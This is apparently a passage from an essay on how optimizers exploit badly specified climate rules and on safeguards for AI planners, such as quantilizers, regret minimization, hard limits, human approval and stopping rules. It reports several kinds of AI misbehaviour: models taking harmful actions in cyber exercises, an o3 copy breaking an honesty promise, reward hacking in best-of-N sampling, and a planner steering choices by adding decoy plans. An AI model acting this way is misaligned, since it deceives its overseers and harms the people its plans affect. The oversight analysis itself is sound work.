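Some mistakes are easy to reverse. A registry can cancel excess credits once it finds them, and a planner who had sprayed aerosols at the wrong latitude could move the injections. But correcting a fuel rule after five years would not bring back the rainforest cleared because of it.

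AI could make this worse by spreading the use of a loophole faster than regulators can respond. Suppose regulators need two years to notice and close a loophole. If its use doubles every year, it will have grown fourfold by then. If software lets developers copy one another and use doubles every three months, it will have grown 256-fold. These rates are invented, but committees and consultations slow regulators, and developers face no similar delay.

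Better software can also shorten the regulators' two years. Satellites and machine learning already reveal forest loss that once went unrecorded, but they help much less with aerosols, because the weather causes the delay there.

### Failures that needed no AI

A sceptic can accept much of this and still argue that AI is the wrong thing to worry about. Banning AI from climate policy would not have stopped factories from making extra HFC-23 or biofuel mandates from driving up land clearing. Human planners with a narrow objective also have reasons to keep quiet about what it misses, such as a bonus or wanting to please a minister.

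A capable model might do better, since it can recognize a badly stated goal and say so. A user who asks a language model to restore the global mean temperature as cheaply as possible can also ask it who would be harmed. Developers can also train models to recognize and report such problems. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to reward traits such as truthfulness, risk awareness and willingness to accept correction, and their models improved on most of the measures tested.

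Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic reported that its models tried to stop the task in some cases. But when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was real, one model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took harmful actions. The late o3 copy sometimes recalled in its written reasoning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, then broke its promise anyway. The optimizers researchers have used for aerosols can't object, because they produce only injection rates.

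### Searching for loopholes first

Regulators can use AI to search for loopholes themselves before they adopt a rule. They could give an AI system the draft rule and a simulated industry, and reward it for earning as much as possible while doing as little good as possible. A program that could adjust a simulated factory's waste rate would quickly have found that the HFC-23 rule paid factories more for producing more waste. Regulators can check each reported loophole by working through the AI's plan for exploiting it, which is much easier than finding the loophole.

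EleutherAI's results are encouraging for using models as testers. After training on some exploits, Qwen models became significantly better at using others they had not seen, but only when someone explicitly asked them to cheat.

Testing could greatly reduce the number of loopholes, but would not find them all. If a rule has 20 loopholes and the tester has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is 12%, and on average two will remain. Developers with similar software may then find those.

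A tester also can't find loopholes that its simulation leaves out. An AI system searching the GTAP model for ways to abuse a biofuel mandate could try a billion strategies without discovering that someone might clear a wild forest, because the model doesn't include that option.

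## Safeguards for AI planners

Searching for loopholes improves a rule before anyone adopts it. An AI planner also needs safeguards while it looks for plans and after people begin to carry one out. There is no real AI climate planner on which to test these safeguards, so the evidence for them comes from mathematics, simulations and experience with other optimizers.

### Separate objectives

When a planner reports temperature, rainfall, food prices and cost as four separate scores, good results on the others can't mask a drought. JUSTICE scored temperature and economic output separately. Biswas and colleagues note that choosing one policy from a set scored this way still requires a utility function, a formula for how much someone values each objective. Software can show how much Arctic ice would be lost in exchange for a bit more rain in India, but governments have to decide whether to accept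 that loss.

The choice also gets harder as people add objectives. If 1,000 plans have unrelated scores on two objectives, only about 7 will be on the Pareto front, meaning that no other plan beats them on both. With five objectives, about 160 will be. An official who faces 160 plans will probably ask the software for a shortlist, which requires weighting the objectives.

Separate scores can also cover different periods. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that measured performance over three time horizons to make the metrics harder to game. A climate planner that reported temperatures after 5, 30 and 100 years would show that keeping coal plants open for their sulphur keeps temperatures lower only at first.

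### Hard limits

People can set constraints, or hard limits, on harms so bad that they don't want a planner to accept them in exchange for any benefit. Cavraro suggests that these limits could cover changes in rainfall or people's access to food and water.

Governments could reject any plan that moves the tropical rain belt by more than 1° of latitude for each degree of warming cancelled. Of the seven aerosol strategies that Brody and colleagues compared, only the three-target controller would meet that limit. A limit of 1.3° would allow three more. Setting a limit is therefore as political as setting a weight, though a limit is easier to explain and check.

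An optimizer often goes right up to a limit because its objective doesn't penalize harm below it. If the model's errors are equally likely in either direction, the real outcome will then cross the limit half the time. Suppose no region may lose more than 5% of its rainfall, and the model's prediction for each region has a standard error of 2 percentage points. To keep each region's risk of exceeding the limit to 5%, the planner must aim for a loss of at most 1.7%. People also cluster at thresholds, and Thomas and Uminsky list this among the ways Soviet managers gamed production targets.

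Safety margins rule out some good plans, and too many limits can rule out every plan. In Brody's model, no mix of the seven strategies could restore mean rainfall along with the five other targets. Governments that made all six targets strict limits would have to relax one or abandon the programme.

Limits on specific harms do not cover harms that nobody listed. The HFC-23 rules, for example, did not stop factories from making extra waste gas, so a planner working under those rules could have recommended that they make more. One way to guard against unlisted harms is to limit large changes of any kind, but this would also block rapid emission cuts. Another is to stay close to plans that people already have experience with.

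### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the better ordinary plans instead of searching for the best possible plan. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, which summarized it in *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a mix of ordinary plans, such as those that experienced agencies might draft, and gives common plans more weight. The quantilizer ranks the plans by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction *q* and draws one at random.

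Keeping only the top tenth makes each surviving plan ten times as likely as it was in the ordinary mix. (The others drop to zero.) No harm can therefore become more than ten times as likely either, and in general

expected harm ≤ (average harm of the ordinary mix) / *q*

The main attraction of the method is that this holds for harms nobody has listed. Suppose one of 1,000 equally common plans would ruin a river and also has the highest score. A maximizer would certainly choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose it 1% of the time, and one with *q* = 0.01 would choose it 10% of the time.

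This method lowers the expected score. If the plans' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 plans averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.7 and the top tenth (*q* = 0.1) average 1.75. Using *q* = 0.1 therefore gives up almost half of the apparent gain. Taylor proved that no other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score.

An agency could get nearly the same result by drafting ten ordinary plans at random and choosing the one with the highest score. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so the tenfold bound still applies. The chosen plan's score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

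Developers of language models do something similar when they generate *N* answers and keep the one scored highest by a reward model, a program trained to grade answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which quality rose and then fell as *N* increased. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies a softer version that picks an answer at random but favours high scores, which lets developers adjust how far the result strays from ordinary answers. These experiments support the general idea of limiting how strongly a system selects for high scores, but they don't test quantilizers on climate plans.

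The guarantee's usefulness depends on how much hidden harm ordinary plans do. If that harm averages *k* standard deviations of the score, copying an ordinary plan at random has an expected value of −*k*, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 guarantees an expected value of at least 1.75 − 10*k*. The quantilizer has the better guarantee only if *k* is below about 0.19, and above that, copying ordinary practice is safer.

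*When to use quantilization* points out that the guarantee disappears if ordinary plans also have unlimited hidden benefits. Suppose a tenth of ordinary plans do 100 units of hidden harm and another tenth do 100 units of hidden good, so ordinary practice breaks even on average. If the harmful tenth have the highest scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always picks one of them and does 100 units of hidden harm. If no plan could do much hidden harm, ordinary optimization may be the better choice, according to the essay.

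For climate planning, the biggest difficulty is finding a safe mix of ordinary plans. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a trusted mix would come from, and warns that lowering *q* can seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails. Home-insulation schemes and forest-credit projects have long records to draw on, but stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) has none. Even the forest-credit record is unreliable, because developers claimed about ten times what they had saved, so a quantilizer that learned from their baselines would start from inflated claims.

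The guarantee also weakens when a planner makes a series of choices. If it quantilizes separately each year with *q* = 0.1, a five-year sequence of choices can become 100,000 times as likely as in ordinary practice. This matters when the harm comes from the sequence, as when a planner pushes in the same direction every year. Drawing a whole five-year plan at once restores the tenfold bound, but the plan must then include rules for responding to surprises.

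### Plans that hold up in several models

A quantilizer limits how far a planner strays from ordinary plans, but those plans may still be scored with a single climate model that is wrong. Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan that does acceptably in many models. One common version minimizes a plan's largest *regret*, the gap between its score and the best score any plan achieves in the same model.

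| Plan | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 | Regret in model 1 | Regret in model 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Plan B wins although it isn't the best in either model. Averaging would also pick it, because it has the highest average score. If B scored 5 and 6, averaging would switch to plan A, but B would still have the lowest maximum regret. People who minimize maximum regret accept a lower average score to avoid a big mistake, and they don't have to say how likely each model is to be right.

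In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 100 versions of an integrated assessment model. The versions combined five social and economic scenarios, five damage functions, two climate models and different assumptions about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The team computed the best emissions path for each version, ran each path in all 100 versions, and looked for the path whose largest regret across the versions was smallest.

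That path cuts carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80% of the candidates reach zero after 2050, and 30% after 2100. Across the 100 versions, peak warming under the chosen path averages 2.2 °C and never exceeds 2.6 °C, compared with an average of 2.6 °C and a maximum of 5 °C for all the paths together.

Fast cuts do better because emitting too much usually does more damage than cutting too much. When a path emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much, the average regret was four times as high as when it emitted 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was fifteen times as high. The worst cases occur under damage functions in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

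Rennels and colleagues also computed the path that maximizes average welfare when all 100 versions count equally. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later, which they take as a sign that averaging models leads to weaker policy. However, the candidate with the smallest *average* regret also reaches zero in 2050, which is puzzling. With equal weights, the plan with the smallest average regret always has the highest average score, because the best score in each model is the same for every plan. (In the table of plans A, B and C, the average regrets are 3.5, 2.5 and 4.5.) So aversion to regret may not explain the whole gap. Part of it could come from how the study measures regret, or from the averaged path not having to be one of the 100 candidates.

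The result also depends on which models are included. Rennels and colleagues had five damage functions but, as they acknowledge, few ways to represent the cost of cutting emissions. A model in which very fast cuts badly disrupt the economy could favour a slower path. The study also leaves out tipping points, and its policies never change as people learn more.

Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change the result. If plan D is added to the example, with a score of −5 in model 1 and 20 in model 2, the largest regrets become 18 for A, 13 for B, 11 for C and 15 for D. C, which used to come last, now wins. An AI system that writes the list of options could steer the decision by adding such a decoy, perhaps without anyone intending it.

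Regret can account for disagreements about values as well as models. The survey *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes a study by Iverson that used the DICE model and varied the weight on environmental and growth objectives, along with the climate's sensitivity and the damage from warming.

The most basic problem is that every model on the list may be wrong. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, raise this problem with earlier work, including some of Manski's own, that minimized regret over six climate models. They propose multiplying each model's regrets by a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how seriously to take the model. If model 2 in the example gets 0.3 and model 1 gets 1, plan A's largest regret drops from 7 to 2.1, below plan B's.

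Dominitz and Manski also add a "residual state" for every possibility that no model describes. Without any assumption about that state, nobody can show that one plan is better than another. They suggest assuming bounds on how well or badly each plan could do in that state. This forces planners to state what they believe about the unknown, but someone still has to choose the bounds, and the theory provides no way to check whether they are right.

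### Human approval

The decoy example is a good reason to separate the system that proposes plans from the people who approve them. Those people should also control the objective, the choice of models and the final list of options. This takes time and expert staff, and approval can become a formality. If a plan contains 1,000 technical choices and five are bad, an official who checks 20 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one. It is better to first identify the choices that would change the ranking of the plans, and check those.

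Reviewers should also judge plans on measures that the planner was not trained on. Dubey and colleagues used this method to find the rainfall error that their narrow objective caused. But if a planner can keep resubmitting, a bad plan will eventually pass by luck. If each bad plan has a 10% chance of passing a test and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 such plans passes is 88%. Reviewers can limit resubmissions or keep some tests in reserve.

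Some harms will not show up in any metric. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can choose metrics in advance for unforeseen problems, so organizations also need to listen to users. For a forest programme, that means asking the people who live in the forest how it affects them.

### Acting in stages and knowing when to stop

Cavraro recommends a staged approach from control engineering. The planner works out a sequence of actions, but people carry out only the first. The planner then measures the result and plans again, so a mistake in the model affects one step before people can correct it. Cavraro expects each step to take from several months to a few years.

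Staged deployment works well when effects show up quickly. A registry could try a new crediting method on 20 projects and compare the results with field measurements before extending it to 2,000. This is harder for solar geoengineering with aerosols, because the weather can hide the effects of a small first stage.

A stopping rule should specify the measurement that ends the programme and who acts on it. Officials should agree on the rule before the programme starts, because people whose jobs or income depend on the programme will have reasons to explain away bad results. A rule can be too sensitive. Suppose officials agree to stop an aerosol programme if any of 50 regions has two one-in-ten dry years in a row. If rainfall varies independently between years and regions, the chance of triggering the rule in a given pair of years is about 40%, even if the aerosols do no harm.

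Stopping SAI is also more dangerous than stopping a subsidy. When a government ends a biofuel subsidy, some farmers lose income and the cleared forest doesn't return, but the incentive to clear more is gone. If SAI ends abruptly, the warming that the aerosols masked returns as a termination shock. Safely phasing out 1 °C of cooling might take 50 years and would add 0.2 °C of warming per decade on top of any new greenhouse warming. If the aerosols were being phased out because they were causing a drought, the drought could continue for much of the phase-out.

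Stopping rules for stratospheric aerosol injection are most useful at the start of deployment, when the aerosols are masking little warming that would return if injection stopped. Later, injections must continue even if operators switch off a faulty AI controller. They would need a simple injection schedule, approved in advance, that they could follow without the AI while they worked out what had gone wrong.

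### Would the EU AI Act apply?

Most of these safeguards are voluntary unless a law requires them. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk assessment and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list eight areas in which a stand-alone system can be high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not climate or environmental policy. The list of uses within each area is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. A system that only recommends carbon taxes, issues forest credits or plans aerosol injections would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

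The closest area is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, classes software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, but not software that optimizes a power grid by forecasting demand. According to the page, errors by an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances could mislead companies and affect the grid's stability, but the system is still not high-risk because it has no direct link to the potential harm. A climate planner would also do harm mostly indirectly, such as through crop prices and rainfall.

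A planner could still come under the rules as part of a larger system. The draft guidelines treat linked AI systems as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a climate planner that helped run a grid's safety controls might be covered. Requiring a human to approve its output would not be enough to exempt it.

Even then, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems do not start until 2 December 2027, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028, the law firm Garrigues reports. Systems in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

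The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, with rules that depend on a model's capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A planner built on a large language model would therefore contain a regulated part, but those rules don't cover how a ministry should choose the planner's objective. There appears to be no public guidance specifically for AI climate planners, so for now a government that wants these safeguards would have to write them into its own contracts and procedures.

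### Matching safeguards to failures

| Failure | Safeguard | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A good total hides a known harm | Separate objectives | Someone must still choose the weights |
| The planner trades away something essential | Hard limit with a safety margin | Plans crowd up to the limit, and too many limits leave no plan |
| An extreme plan does harm that nobody listed | Quantilizer, or stopping the search early | Needs ordinary plans that are already fairly safe |
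| A plan works in only one model | Minimizing the largest regret | Every model may be wrong, and decoys can change the result |
| The planner looks good only on its own score | Measures outside its training, and accounts from affected people | A planner can pass by luck if it resubmits often |
| The seller controls the measurements | Independent baselines and auditors | The baseline remains an estimate |
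| Officials approve whatever the planner proposes | Separate proposers and deciders, with checks on the choices that matter most | Takes time and independent experts |
| Harm appears after the programme starts | Stages and stopping rules agreed beforehand | Weather can hide the harm, and stopping SAI abruptly is dangerous |
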